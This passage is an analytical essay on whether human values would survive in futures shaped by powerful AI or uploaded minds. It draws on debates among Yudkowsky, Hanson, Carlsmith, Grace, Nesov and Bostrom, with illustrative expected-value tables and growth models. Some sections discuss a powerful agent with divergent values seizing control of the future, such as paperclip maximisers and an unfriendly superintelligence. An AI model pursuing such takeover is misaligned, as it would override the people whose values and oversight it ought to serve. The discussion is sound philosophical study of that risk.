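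Carlsmith discusses a general form of this problem under the name "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary cases because people formed both by thinking about those cases. A very powerful agent searches a much larger range of possibilities, and the one it likes best may lie far outside the range where the values agree. If the values do not agree at all there, the agent's favourite future is no better by our standards than one picked at random.

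Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines that share a track for many stops and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious moralists both approve of giving to charity, but Alexander suggests that at the extreme, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the religious moralist would have us sing songs of praise forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith does not think this proves that a powerful agent's values must be exactly right. He says we would need to know much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

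Fragility is therefore a matter of degree. It is how much worse the future gets when the aims of those who shape it change by a given amount, and it depends on which aims change and how much power their holders have. The mind without boredom ruins the future because it controls all of it and accepts only what it thinks best. If it controlled only one concert hall, it would put on the same concert every night, but we could go somewhere else.

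### Other people's values

Human beings also differ in their values, so Carlsmith asks why the argument from extremes should not apply between them. Two people who want to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each one's ideal universe could then be nearly worthless to the other. A person might even have to distrust her future self, because reading a book or falling in love could slightly but permanently change what she wants. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. But Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky's assumptions lead towards it unless we modify them or add some fact about human beings that blocks it.

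One such fact would be that people come to agree when they reflect for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient claim that nobody has yet defended. Each of us starts with conflicting wishes, and the values we end up with may depend on small accidents in how we sort them out.

Grace accepts that people may still disagree however much they reflect. Human values would then cover a range, and even one person could end up at different places in it. She concludes, more hopefully, that if a machine's values fall within that range, you should expect to do no worse than if other humans decided the long-run future. She grants that you could still lose a great deal if a future run on your own values would be vastly better than one run on your neighbour's and you had expected some share in deciding it.

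A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that if adding agents with different values makes things worse for us, then ordinary population growth should too, because each new person wants something slightly different and reduces everyone else's share of power. The commenter doubted that a person would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even with a larger share of power. This is a good reply to anyone who fears newcomers only because their values differ. As the commenter acknowledged, it fails if the newcomers form a coalition against those already here.

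Carlsmith thinks much of the problem comes from imagining that a single agent gains control of everything and then pursues its aims without limit. People have never shared all their values, and they live together partly by preventing anyone from gaining that much power. But he warns that dividing power is not enough if none of those who hold it want anything good. A world in which one machine maximises staples and another maximises thumbtacks may be little better than a world of paperclips, even if the two trade peacefully. He thinks agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but do not need to rule.

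### Uploads begin with human values

Yudkowsky's condition is detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals. Few inheritances could be more detailed than a copy of a brain. On her first day, an uploaded lawyer is bored by the same things as before, cares about the same friends and uses the same standards to judge whether she is living well. Nobody has had to write her values down or train a machine to imitate them. If unmodified uploads shape the future, it meets the condition about as well as a future shaped by the people they came from.

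This assumes that uploads are conscious. If they are not, someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of consciousness must regard a world of only uploads as worthless from the start, whatever its inhabitants seem to want. If they are conscious, the argument from a missing value applies to them only if somebody edits their minds or their values drift.

Editing is the more direct danger because it could remove a component of human values altogether. Hanson expects engineers to adjust em minds, and an employer with a lot of dull work would have an obvious reason to switch off boredom. Grace's comparison with faces doesn't address this danger, because the component would be removed deliberately. But a bookkeeper who never got bored would not make the whole future monotonous unless she controlled it. The danger would be much greater if the people who decided what to build had edited themselves in the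 same way.

Drift is more likely to weaken many components a little than to remove one. Suppose each round of copying and retraining takes 1 percent off each of the ten components in the earlier formulas. After 7 rounds, each component is at about 93 percent of its original strength. Total worth is also at about 93 percent if the components add, but at about 50 percent if they multiply. After 50 rounds, it is at about 60 percent if they add and less than 1 percent if they multiply. Someone who thinks the components multiply should therefore not be reassured that each step is small.

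That calculation assumes that every change is for the worse and that nobody corrects any of them. But some components might grow stronger, and uploads who still had human metamorals might notice they were losing something and try to get it back. Unlike us, they could also store early copies of themselves and run them again centuries later. Yudkowsky thinks a lost value stays lost because nobody is left who wants it back. But a value preserved in a stored copy could return even after everyone else had lost it, if somebody had a reason to run the copy.

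### If their values never change

If nobody edits the uploads and their values never drift, the argument from a missing component fails, but their world could still turn out badly.

Most ems would descend from so few people that even perfect copying would preserve the values of a small and unusual group. These would still be human values, and Grace thinks the rest of us should not expect much worse from these ems than from other humans. If a single clan gained control of everything, most of those excluded would be right to worry. As long as there are many clans and none can dictate to the others, they would have to get along with people who want different things, much as we do.

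Uploaded minds could also remain capable of boredom and still repeat the same work. A lawyer who would be bored by her hundredth similar contract could complete a million if a fresh spur handled each one. Each copy would be rested and interested, and none would remember the other contracts. From the outside, this is close to Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated experience, although nobody in it has lost any human value.

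How bad that would be depends on whether we want variety within each life or across the whole world. Millions of people eat much the same breakfast every morning, and few of us think that makes any one breakfast worthless. But those people go on to have different days, while most of the lawyer's copies would do nothing except work on the contract.

Under Yudkowsky's third premise, even uploads who keep all their values would also face a problem, because working to bring about what they value takes time and money. Uploads on subsistence wages would have little of either, so they could do things for their own sake only with what was left after work.

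## Two different grounds for approval

Suppose Clara and David would both accept an upload future. Clara expects uploads to keep making friends, playing music and telling jokes, and she would be horrified to learn that they did nothing but work. David thinks they may well do nothing but work, but he believes an upload who is conscious and content with her job has a good life. Proof that uploads would give up music might change Clara's mind, but it would not change David's.

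Expected value makes the difference exact. List the ways the future could go, and give each outcome o a probability p(o) and a value u(o) by the standards of the person judging. The expected value of the future is then

EV = the sum of p(o) × u(o) over all outcomes o

Clara approves because she expects the future to contain particular good things, so her approval depends on her forecast, p. David approves because of his values, u, which are broad enough to count many different outcomes as good.

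### Narrow and broad values under three forecasts

This example has three possible outcomes. In outcome A, uploads lead rich lives, with friends, art and time to themselves. In B, they are conscious and willing, but their lives are drudgery. In C, the work gets done and nobody is conscious. Clara, who has narrow values, scores A at 1, B at 0.02 and C at 0. David agrees with her about A and C but scores B at 0.8. The table shows the expected value for Clara and David under three forecasts, with the probabilities of A, B and C in that order. The figures are illustrative.

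| Values (A, B, C) | Hopeful forecast (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | Agnostic forecast (0.05, 0.45, 0.50) | Bleak forecast (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (1, 0.02, 0) | 0.607 | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| Broad (1, 0.8, 0) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.084 |

Clara's score under the hopeful forecast, for instance, is 0.60 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.607.

Suppose a future must score at least 0.3 for Clara or David to approve of it. This threshold serves only to compare the cases. Clara approves under the hopeful forecast but not under the agnostic one. David approves under both, so his approval requires much less confidence about what uploads will do with their lives. Both reject the future under the bleak forecast.

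Even with his broad values, David's approval depends on some facts. If he thinks rich lives are impossible, he needs at least a 37.5 percent chance of conscious, willing drudgery to approve, since 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. Clara needs roughly a 29 percent chance of rich lives, even if she is certain that uploads will be conscious.

Someone could have broader values than David's. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the thread under Yudkowsky's essay on fragile value, one commenter argued that a paperclip maximiser would not be dull, because it would have to master fusion, nanotechnology and the dismantling of planets. A person who gave such feats 0.8 even if nobody was there to enjoy them would approve under every forecast in the table, but she would also have to be nearly indifferent to whether anyone was conscious. Another participant, Jordan, thought a distant future with a few rival paperclip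 maximisers might be quite interesting, but said this was no reason to side with them.

Many people who approve will be both hopeful and broad-minded, and they cannot say how much of their approval comes from each. Suppose Clara starts out agnostic, with an approval of 0.059, and reaches 0.88 after adopting David's values and the hopeful forecast. Changing her forecast first adds 0.548, and then changing her values adds 0.273. Changing her values first adds 0.351, and then changing her forecast adds 0.47. The total is the same, but each one's share depends on the order. A more useful test is to remove one ground and see whether the other is enough.

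### Supposing the forecast false

To test what a person's approval rests on, suppose that her forecast has proved wrong and ask whether she still approves. If she does, her approval rests on broad values. The answer can depend on which part of the forecast we suppose false. David would still approve if music were lost, but not if uploads felt nothing.

In December 2008, Yudkowsky tried something similar by asking Hanson what he would do with unlimited power that had no side effects and was not bound by the known laws of physics. He asked this in "Not Taking Over the World", a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky wanted to rule out every answer of the form "I had to". Someone who can have any outcome she likes does not need to forecast anything, so her choice shows only what she values.

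Hanson replied that he would think very carefully and decide whom to ask for advice. Yudkowsky then asked what advice Hanson would give if the economist Tyler Cowen had the power. Hanson said he would advise against sudden moves. He added that working out an answer now would take a lot of effort, and the problem seemed unlikely to arise. This advice is sensible, but it leaves his u unspecified. He also said that he approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans and objected only that they might draw attention away from more likely scenarios.

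A commenter on Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) separated the two grounds without a thought experiment. The commenter did not believe that an artificial intelligence would suddenly become powerful enough to rule the world, but wrote that anyone who did would have to consider what the machine should want. On that assumption, Yudkowsky's intentions seemed correct to the commenter, who therefore disagreed with him about p but not about u.

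### What Hanson's approval rests on

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's approval rested on a prediction. In "True Sources of Disagreement", he guessed that Hanson was content for machines with arbitrary motives to do most of the solar system's work because he expected existing law to keep protecting humans. On this view, the machines would not dare to break the law for fear of losing its protection themselves. In the replies that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson answered with points about growth rates and economic models but did not say whether the guess was right.

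The day before, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson had described the em scenario he preferred. People, like his contract lawyer, would authorise copies on borrowed or rented hardware only if they expected those copies to have lives worth living. Ems would leave humans alone mainly because exterminating them would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among ems. Both claims are forecasts, but the first also involves something Hanson counts as good, namely lives worth living.

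Hanson's argument from trillions of additional lives holds even if ems lose art and close friendship, but only as long as they still find their lives worth living. In this argument he resembles David, in that he has broad values about what a life can contain and predicts that the people living it will be glad of it.

His other reasons depend on forecasts to different degrees. The claim in *The Age of Em* that its world would do well on honesty and warmth depends on a forecast, and would fail if ems turned out to be cold and deceitful. Much of the score he gave the em stage in 2016 came from the chance that civilisation would continue beyond it, so the score would fall if ems proved to be a dead end, however happy they were. His preference for descendants spread across a million galaxies would hold under almost any forecast of their values, but he did not say what would make their existence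 worthwhile.

Some of Hanson's remarks could express either ground. In the thread on fragile value, he asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values were unlikely only in the stage after ours. He may have been forecasting that good values are common and will probably turn up again, or he may have meant that many other sets of values would have been good too, so no luck was needed.

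The same problem comes up in Hanson's debate with Grace, which Lantz paraphrased. Grace said she would not mind coming to enjoy different foods but would not want to stop caring about having food she liked. Her values are broad about which foods she enjoys but narrow about enjoyment itself. Hanson asked for a specific change that worried her, and she suggested artificial minds that wanted only to make a profit. He answered that people already want to make a profit. He may have expected profit-seekers to keep wanting other things too, as people do, or he may not have minded if they stopped. Lantz also reports Hanson saying that he was most confident in predicting that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. Grace could accept that prediction and still be just as worried.

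On the whole, Hanson's statements fit broad values better than approval by forecast, provided em lives are worth living. But he does not say in any of these exchanges what discovery about ems would turn him against their world, so we cannot tell how broad his values are.

### *Value Deathism* and its thread

In October 2010 the artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an attack on the views of the institute where Yudkowsky worked. The "scary idea" was that an advanced artificial intelligence without a provably friendly design would probably become superhuman very quickly, with a mind too unlike ours to make humans happy or keep them around. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. He doubted that human value was particularly fragile, since it had changed throughout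 history and already took several forms. Hanson agreed that it was "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. He thought that trying to prevent this with a world government any time soon would be riskier than letting it happen.

Vladimir Nesov (2010) answered both men in *Value Deathism*, comparing their attitude to the way people deal with death. Because death is terrible and seems almost impossible to avoid, people persuade themselves either that it is an illusion, as believers in an afterlife do, or that it is desirable. Nesov thought people were making the same mistake about the loss of human values. He argued that future agents with other values would not shape the future according to ours, so it would be far less good than it could have been, whether the change was sudden or gradual. The loss might be unavoidable, but he did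 not think that made it acceptable.

Nesov's two rationalisations correspond to the two grounds for approval. Someone who says the loss is an illusion is predicting that our values, or something like them, will survive in some form. Someone who says the loss is desirable, or at least no great harm, is relying on broad values. Nesov suspected that both were ways to cope with bad news. He might be right about some people's motives, but that would not show that their predictions were wrong or their values insincere.

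One commenter objected that accepting value drift was itself a value judgement, that people really held it, and that Nesov could not simply dismiss it. Someone defending the post replied that the judgement was wrong almost by definition, because a future that nobody optimises must be worse than one that somebody does. Someone else pointed out that "optimised" means nothing until we say by whose values. After drift, the future would be worse by the old values and better by the new ones.

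Even if we stick to the old values, the argument from definition shows only that a drifted future is not the best possible one, which Hanson had already granted when he called it "not ideal". How much worse it is depends on u. If everyone ended up with willing drudgery instead of rich lives, Clara would lose 0.98 and David only 0.2. Nesov's stronger claim, that the future would be nowhere near as good, therefore holds only if the old values are narrow as well as lost to drift.

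Another commenter under *Value Deathism* suspected that people who seem to have broad values are really making a forecast. The commenter wrote that anyone comfortable with a world shaped by other values is probably not thinking about terminal values, meaning the things we want for their own sake. More likely, they expect humanity or its successors to understand those values better and get better at acting on them. The commenter had struggled to explain how different minds could be. Listeners imagined a paperclip maximiser as a quirky, very intelligent person who loved paperclips.

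This probably describes some people who approve of strange futures, but one participant in the thread said it did not describe him. He wanted mankind's values to change a little with every birth and every copy of an uploaded human. He compared them to mankind's musical tastes, a collage to which new people keep contributing. Somebody suggested that he and Nesov might agree, if he meant change through reflection and Nesov meant change through accident or evolution. He replied that he did not mean reflection, and that he and Nesov simply had "different aspirations for the future."

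Nesov would not accept even that. He thought they had failed to communicate, because a real disagreement had to be about whether some claim was true. We can look back on a choice and see that we should have chosen differently, so he thought there were undiscovered facts about what we ought to prefer. The other man doubted that careful thinkers would all end up with the same principles.

If Nesov is right, u contains a forecast of its own, because it depends on what David and Clara would think if they knew more and had thought longer. David may say that willing drudgery is nearly as good as a rich life, and Clara despises it, but either might change their mind. The test can still show what each of them approves of now, but not whether that judgement would last.

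Some of the disagreement also came from a vague use of "our values". One commenter distinguished the values of modern, educated Westerners from those common to all human civilisations, such as the belief that it is wrong to stab someone who has just saved your life. The commenter thought Yudkowsky usually meant the shared core, while Goertzel and Hanson meant the modern set when they said values had changed before. Many people have abandoned the customs of their ancestors and lived well, but if the shared core has never changed, we have no historical evidence of how well people would live without it.

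Another participant hoped values would keep changing, because newer values rest on better information. Our ancestors disapproved of lending at interest, but this participant believed they would have changed their minds if they had seen how loans work in a modern economy. Such cases, like the changes that came from reflection, give us little reason to trust value drift, which is change that no new fact explains.

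### If the alternatives are worse

Hanson's remark about world government gives a reason to accept drift even if the result isn't good, as long as it is better than what we would get by trying to prevent drift.

Suppose Clara holds the agnostic forecast and so values the em future at 0.059. A world government could stop that future. The result would be worth 0.9 if the government ruled well and nothing if it became a tyranny. Clara should favour the attempt if the chance of good government is above about 6.6 percent, because 0.9 × 0.066 is about 0.059. If the chance is 5 percent, she should leave the ems alone, even though she thinks their world is close to worthless. David, who values the same future at 0.41, should want a chance of about 46 percent before supporting the attempt.

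This also explains why Yudkowsky told Hanson that people should take almost any risk to prevent a future empty of value. If the em future is worth almost nothing, even a tiny chance of preventing it justifies the attempt. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's forecast but has David's values would take far fewer risks.

A comparison with something bad therefore shows only that the em future is not worth preventing. It can show more if the alternative is good. Hanson's 2012 comparison added ems to a world much like ours, so someone who thinks our world is good, and that the ems improve it, has reason to call the result good too. The claim that ems improve it still depends on p and u.

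### If nobody can prevent it

Hanson's point that individuals have little influence is not a reason to approve of the em future, and neither is the stronger claim that this future is inevitable. Inevitability would rule out the alternatives in the table without changing any of the scores.

One commenter on *Value Deathism* disagreed, arguing that what is possible affects what we ought to want. The commenter gave the example of a person whose aim in life is to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. The commenter wrote that this person, on learning that the task is impossible, should stop trying and even stop wanting to do it.

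It seems healthy to give up a wish that cannot come true, but a patient who learns that her illness is incurable may stop looking for a cure and still think, correctly, that it would be better to be well. The geometer's case is also unusually clear because there is a proof of impossibility. Nobody has proved that value drift is unavoidable, and people who give up on preventing it too early may help make it unavoidable.

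Another participant meant to mock Nesov with "ruler-of-the-universe deathism", writing that it would be great to be the sole ruler of the universe, but that this was unlikely, so there was no point in trying, and trying might even do harm. The joke works against the view that we must fight for whatever we want. But the speaker in it gives up on ruling the universe while still thinking it would be great, which is exactly what Nesov asked of people who expect to lose the future.

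The charge of "sour grapes" that one participant made against Hanson in 2012 applies to people who do persuade themselves. We can test for it by asking whether someone would prevent the em future if she could do so by pressing a button, with no sacrifice or side effects. If she would press it, her approval came from the future's inevitability or from the sacrifices needed to resist it. If she would not, she thinks the future is worth having, or at least that it is not hers to prevent. Yudkowsky's question about unlimited power was a broader version of this test, and Hanson did not say what he would do with such power.

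People can also make peace with a future without approving of it. One commenter claimed that everything is always OK, because being OK is a state of mind we can reach even when we cannot change the world. But the commenter still ranked outcomes and put a high value on futures that shared our values. Hanson's "ok (if not ideal)" may express only this kind of acceptance. Other people stop worrying because they will be dead by then. Someone in the thread replied that you would not accept $1,000 a year for life if it meant your family would be tortured a minute after your death.

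Inevitability therefore supports at most the claim that the em future is not worth trying to prevent, and only to the extent that this future is inevitable.

### If the choice belongs to our successors

Some people think our descendants are entitled to choose their own values. The man who wanted human values to keep changing told Nesov that the future was "not ours to lose", because a growing population of agents with rights of their own would share it. He argued that our claim on the distant future must be fairly weak and that we know too little to plan it. He thought it would be better to leave those decisions until later, when people would know better what they wanted and how to get it.

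The case for letting later people decide mixes two arguments. One is a forecast that they will decide better because they will know more. It fails if they turn out to want things that we would find worthless however much they knew. The other is that they have a right to decide, which holds even when they decide badly. Respecting that right doesn't require approving of what they choose. Parents may think that they have no right to stop their daughter's marriage and still think that she is marrying the wrong man.

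A right of this kind implies that we should not prevent the future even if it would be worth preventing, which is somewhat different from concluding that it is "not worth preventing". Nesov rejected the appeal to rights altogether because he thought rights were only a way for people with different preferences to coordinate.

In the earlier thread on fragile value, one participant brought up the Kzinti, a warlike science fiction species whose ideal world includes hierarchy, duels to the death and females without minds. The participant found Kzinti morality repugnant for humans but thought the Kzinti had a moral right to it. Another participant replied that respect for other people's values is one of our own values, and that it contradicts itself if we apply it consistently, because we would have to respect even those who respect nobody. This participant argued that at some point we have to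 put our own values first.

Yudkowsky raised another objection in a thought experiment about a person with unlimited power. He allowed that she could leave the decision to others, but said she would still be responsible for the consequences. She also could not say that humanity had handed over to a successor, because none would exist unless she chose to create one.

Once an em (an uploaded mind) exists, she may well have a right to live as she likes. But she had no such right before anyone made her, so her rights cannot settle whether people should create a world of ems, or what kind they should create.

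Someone who values successors' choice for its own sake can count it towards "good". One commenter on *Value Deathism* wanted future decisions to be made by those who had seen what the future was like. The commenter hoped to be one of them but did not insist on it. For such a person, a future whose inhabitants choose for themselves scores higher in u than the same future without that choice, so valuing successors' choice is another kind of broad value.

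Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a similar preference in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful artificial intelligence to act on what humanity would want after enough reflection, not on his own opinions. Hanson answered that "even very meta loves are loves", meaning that a preference for a procedure is still somebody's preference, and that many people would treat an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it, even though both are doing what they want.

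Hanson's point applies equally to people who want to leave the future to our descendants. They too have a preference about how it should go, and they need to check that the em world would satisfy it. If employers copy only the workers who never ask for time off, the ems who would have chosen a different life will not exist.

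## Whether upload societies would keep anything of value by themselves

Clara approves of an upload future only because she expects uploads to still have friends, music and time to themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks whether evolution would preserve these things if nobody steered it. He argues that we have no good grounds for confidence that they will last, though he says at both the start and end of the paper that he is not predicting their loss. If he is right, Clara should give up her forecast without assuming that uploads will lose these things.

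### The record of progress

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the relentless optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Its supporters point out that life began without minds and went on to produce consciousness, language and reason, and that in the last few centuries people have come to live longer, produce more and know more. They infer that the evolution of genes, ideas and technology will keep going in a good direction.

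One objection is that we may have been lucky. Suppose life appeared on a million planets and died out on 99.9 percent of them before anyone there could wonder about its origin. Thinkers on the other 1,000 planets would look back on a long history of success, and they would be wrong to conclude that success had been likely. Because of this observation selection effect, as Bostrom calls it, we would see the same history whether intelligent life nearly always arises or hardly ever does. He argues that someone who gave the two possibilities even odds before looking at our past should still give them even odds afterwards. He thinks a careful study of the details of evolution might overcome this problem, but he doesn't attempt one.

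He puts more weight on another objection, which applies even if progress was almost inevitable until now. The traits that selection favours depend on circumstances, and uploads would live in very different circumstances from ours.

Progress is more than an illusion created by judging the past by present values. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of a later book by Bostrom, one commenter pointed out that the pharaohs would have envied our painless dentistry, since people have always wanted health and long life. But that gives us no reason to think selection will keep supplying what people have always wanted.

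### Bostrom's two scenarios

In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, people upload and copy themselves, and researchers gradually learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. Uploads then begin to buy abilities instead of keeping their own. An upload might rent arithmetic when she does her accounts, hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and let an executive module read her goals and manage her life. Some uploads would prefer to do these things themselves, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, but they would be less efficient and over time would lose out to those who outsource.

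Giving up abilities one at a time can look sensible to an upload at every step. Suppose she has 100 abilities that she values equally, and each time she gives one up she gets twice as much of all the others. If she simply adds up their value, the first trade raises the total from 100 to 198, and every later trade raises it further until only two abilities are left. But she would be overlooking the possibility that, without some of the abilities she gave up, there would be no one to enjoy the rest.

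Human-like minds might survive in an upload society if they turned out to be the most efficient bundles of abilities. Perhaps a mathematics module works well only with a language module made to fit it, and both need a matching executive module. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design only for brain tissue, which cannot copy its parts or send large amounts of data from one head to another.

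The structures that replaced us could be smaller than a person or much larger. Bostrom compares the large ones to companies and states, which we value only for what they do for people, and the small ones to diseased brain tissue that a surgeon removes to help the rest of the brain work. If only such structures remained, the world could be rich and technologically advanced without containing anyone whose welfare mattered. Bostrom calls such a world "A Disneyland with no children" in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Scott Alexander quotes in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014). He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their lives can go well or badly.

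In Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but stop doing most of what makes life worthwhile. His list includes humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, philosophy, friendship, parenting and sport. We enjoy these things because the inclination to do them helped our ancestors, but the same inclination might not help uploads. The fittest upload might be one who works without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

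Clara has reason to fear both scenarios, but David needs to worry only about the Mindless Outsourcers, as long as the workers in the other scenario are willing.

### Why the present is a poor guide

Someone might object that people have more leisure and music than their ancestors did, even though competition has never stopped. Bostrom answers that humans are currently out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that our inclinations no longer fit the conditions we live in. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him. Hardly anyone does this, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

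If technology and society froze in their present state, people would probably evolve a direct wish for offspring or a strong dislike of contraception, unless cultural change produced these attitudes sooner. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, regards large families as a blessing, and averages nine children per woman.

Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Income has risen for about two hundred years, partly because people want few children and children take so long to grow up. Uploads would not have to grow up, and Bostrom thinks their numbers could double within days. Even settling space at the speed of light wouldn't help for long. Between the tenth and twentieth years of expansion, the volume within reach would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold.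 Unless something limited copying, average income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to make many copies. Hanson's argument about wages reaches the same conclusion.

Our free time may depend on production temporarily growing faster than population. If so, the last two centuries are weak evidence about uploads, because uploads could copy themselves fast enough for population to catch up almost at once.

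### Display and useful by-products

People danced and joked long before contraception, so disequilibrium does not explain everything we do for fun. A common explanation is that such behaviour signals qualities that are hard to observe. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health. An upload lawyer who makes her clients laugh might likewise be showing that she has ability to spare. If so, humour could survive competition because it brings in work.

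Bostrom thinks it is hard to rule out that upload societies would keep some valuable activities, such as joking, as displays of ability, but he wouldn't rely on it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they reproduce by copying. Uploads may also have easier ways to prove what they can do. Lenders already look at bank statements more than at expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly wouldn't need to judge its abilities from its jokes. The displays that survived also wouldn't all be worth having. Bostrom says they might be like a nightingale's song or like a toad's croak. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, used to destroy great quantities of their own wealth in ceremonies where chiefs competed for rank.

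Other good things might come about because they are useful. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, considers a future in which nobody aims at what is good overall. Such a future would probably still contain much knowledge and engineering, since almost any goal requires them. If these things are also good in themselves, the future is better for having them, whatever people's reasons for producing them.

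This partly answers Yudkowsky, who thinks valuable things need somebody who values them. But people usually make less of something if they want it only as a means. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, and she ends up with far more than Bob, who buys books because it is useful to be well read. People who value discovery for its own sake can therefore expect something from a competitive upload society, but those who value friendship can expect only as much of it as helps a team do its work.

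### Extinct or only outgrown

Bostrom calls conscious agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their hobbies, in the wide sense of things worth doing for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways other agents might outcompete them. Eudaemonic agents might lose everything they own and die out, or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps with no fall in their numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

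In a simple model, two groups each start with one unit of resources and can earn 2 percent per period on what they own. One group, the strivers, reinvests all its income. The other, the hobbyists, spends half its income on things it enjoys, so its resources grow at only 1 percent per period. With continuous compounding, the strivers own e^(0.02t) units after t periods and the hobbyists own e^(0.01t).

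| Periods | Hobbyists | Strivers | Hobbyists relative to strivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 148 | 22,000 | 0.0067 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 485 million | 0.00005 |

After 1,000 periods the hobbyists are tiny compared with the strivers, but they have grown about 22,000-fold and nobody has taken anything from them. Anyone who wants many good lives should be delighted with this result, although the hobbyists no longer have much say in how the world is run.

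In the model, there is always more to acquire. If the world instead contained only a million units, the two groups would own all of it after about 690 periods, with about 1,000 units going to the hobbyists and the other 999,000 to the strivers. Because the strivers grow twice as fast, the hobbyists end up with roughly the square root of the total. In a world of a trillion units, they would own about a million, but their share would be about 0.0001% instead of 0.1%.

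Once the world is full, one group can grow only at the other's expense. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models this kind of competition with the replicator equation, which biologists use to track how the make-up of a population changes:

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the total, f is its growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate of all groups, weighted by share. A group that grows more slowly than average loses share. The group can still become richer while the total is growing, but once the total stops growing, a smaller share means fewer resources.

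If the strivers can take over the hobbyists' resources, and the two rates still differ by 1 percent, the hobbyists fall from 1,000 units to one in about 690 further periods and keep shrinking. If the law protects what they own, they keep their 1,000 units. Bostrom doubts that the hobbyists could protect their property in the long run against much stronger competitors.

Even if they could, Bostrom would call the outcome a disaster. He compares the strivers to a fire that burns up resources the eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. Without competition, the hobbyists in the model would have filled the world and owned a million units. Competition leaves them with 0.1 percent of that, though they are still a thousand times better off than when they started. Bostrom compares the outcome with the best possible one, while Hanson, who asked in 2012 whether a world with ems is better than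 one without them, would compare it with the starting point.

### Would uploads stay human by default?

Something of value might survive without any protection if human minds were too hard to replace. As Hanson has argued since 2008, uploads would still depend heavily on what they inherit from human minds. Engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, but they could hardly redesign it from scratch, so for some time they would be limited to small adjustments.

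A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argued that, unless somebody alters it, an emulation keeps all the evolved traits of a human brain, including a strong resistance to giving away its labour to an employer. The commenter added that evolution seldom abandons a design that works, which is why our eyes still have a blind spot. If humour and affection are tied to the abilities that employers pay for, as the blind spot is to the rest of the eye, competition would preserve them too.

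Another commenter pointed out that an upload's employer might be her own clan. Giving the clan all her labour would then be much like helping her family, which evolution has favoured in humans. Selection could work through this inherited loyalty without changing anybody's brain, so an upload might keep every human feeling and still spend her whole life at work.

Scott Alexander (2016) raises the strongest objection in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, where he thinks that small adjustments could remove most of what uploads inherit. Hanson himself suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality to save time. Alexander adds that employers could apply the equivalent of stimulant drugs to one part of the brain without side effects elsewhere. An upload who began to think about philosophy while drafting a contract would get a larger dose. Employers might also control the parts of the brain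 that produce feelings of reward, so that workers never wanted to do anything except their current task.

Alexander also expects brain science to advance quickly once there are uploads. Researchers could test a change on thousands of copies of the same person and use a backup to restore any that went wrong. If the researchers were uploads running at a thousand times human speed, they could do a thousand years of work in one calendar year. So even if minds are hard to redesign today, they might not stay that way for very long.

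Alexander then imagines the same process across a whole economy. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and the chief executive with software, because each change raises profits. Banks that lend only to grow replace its shareholders, and its batteries go into lorries that carry materials to other companies like it. Eventually there are mines, factories and perhaps spacecraft, but no one who benefits from them. Alexander sees an em economy as an early stage of this process, in which workers have already lost part of their humanity.

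Somebody has to own these companies, and an owner could spend the profits on a yacht. The economy Alexander describes therefore requires owners to disappear or to reinvest everything. The growth model gives a reason to think this could happen, since a company that pays for yachts grows more slowly than one that doesn't. But the model also implies that companies whose owners buy yachts could survive for as long as the law protected them.

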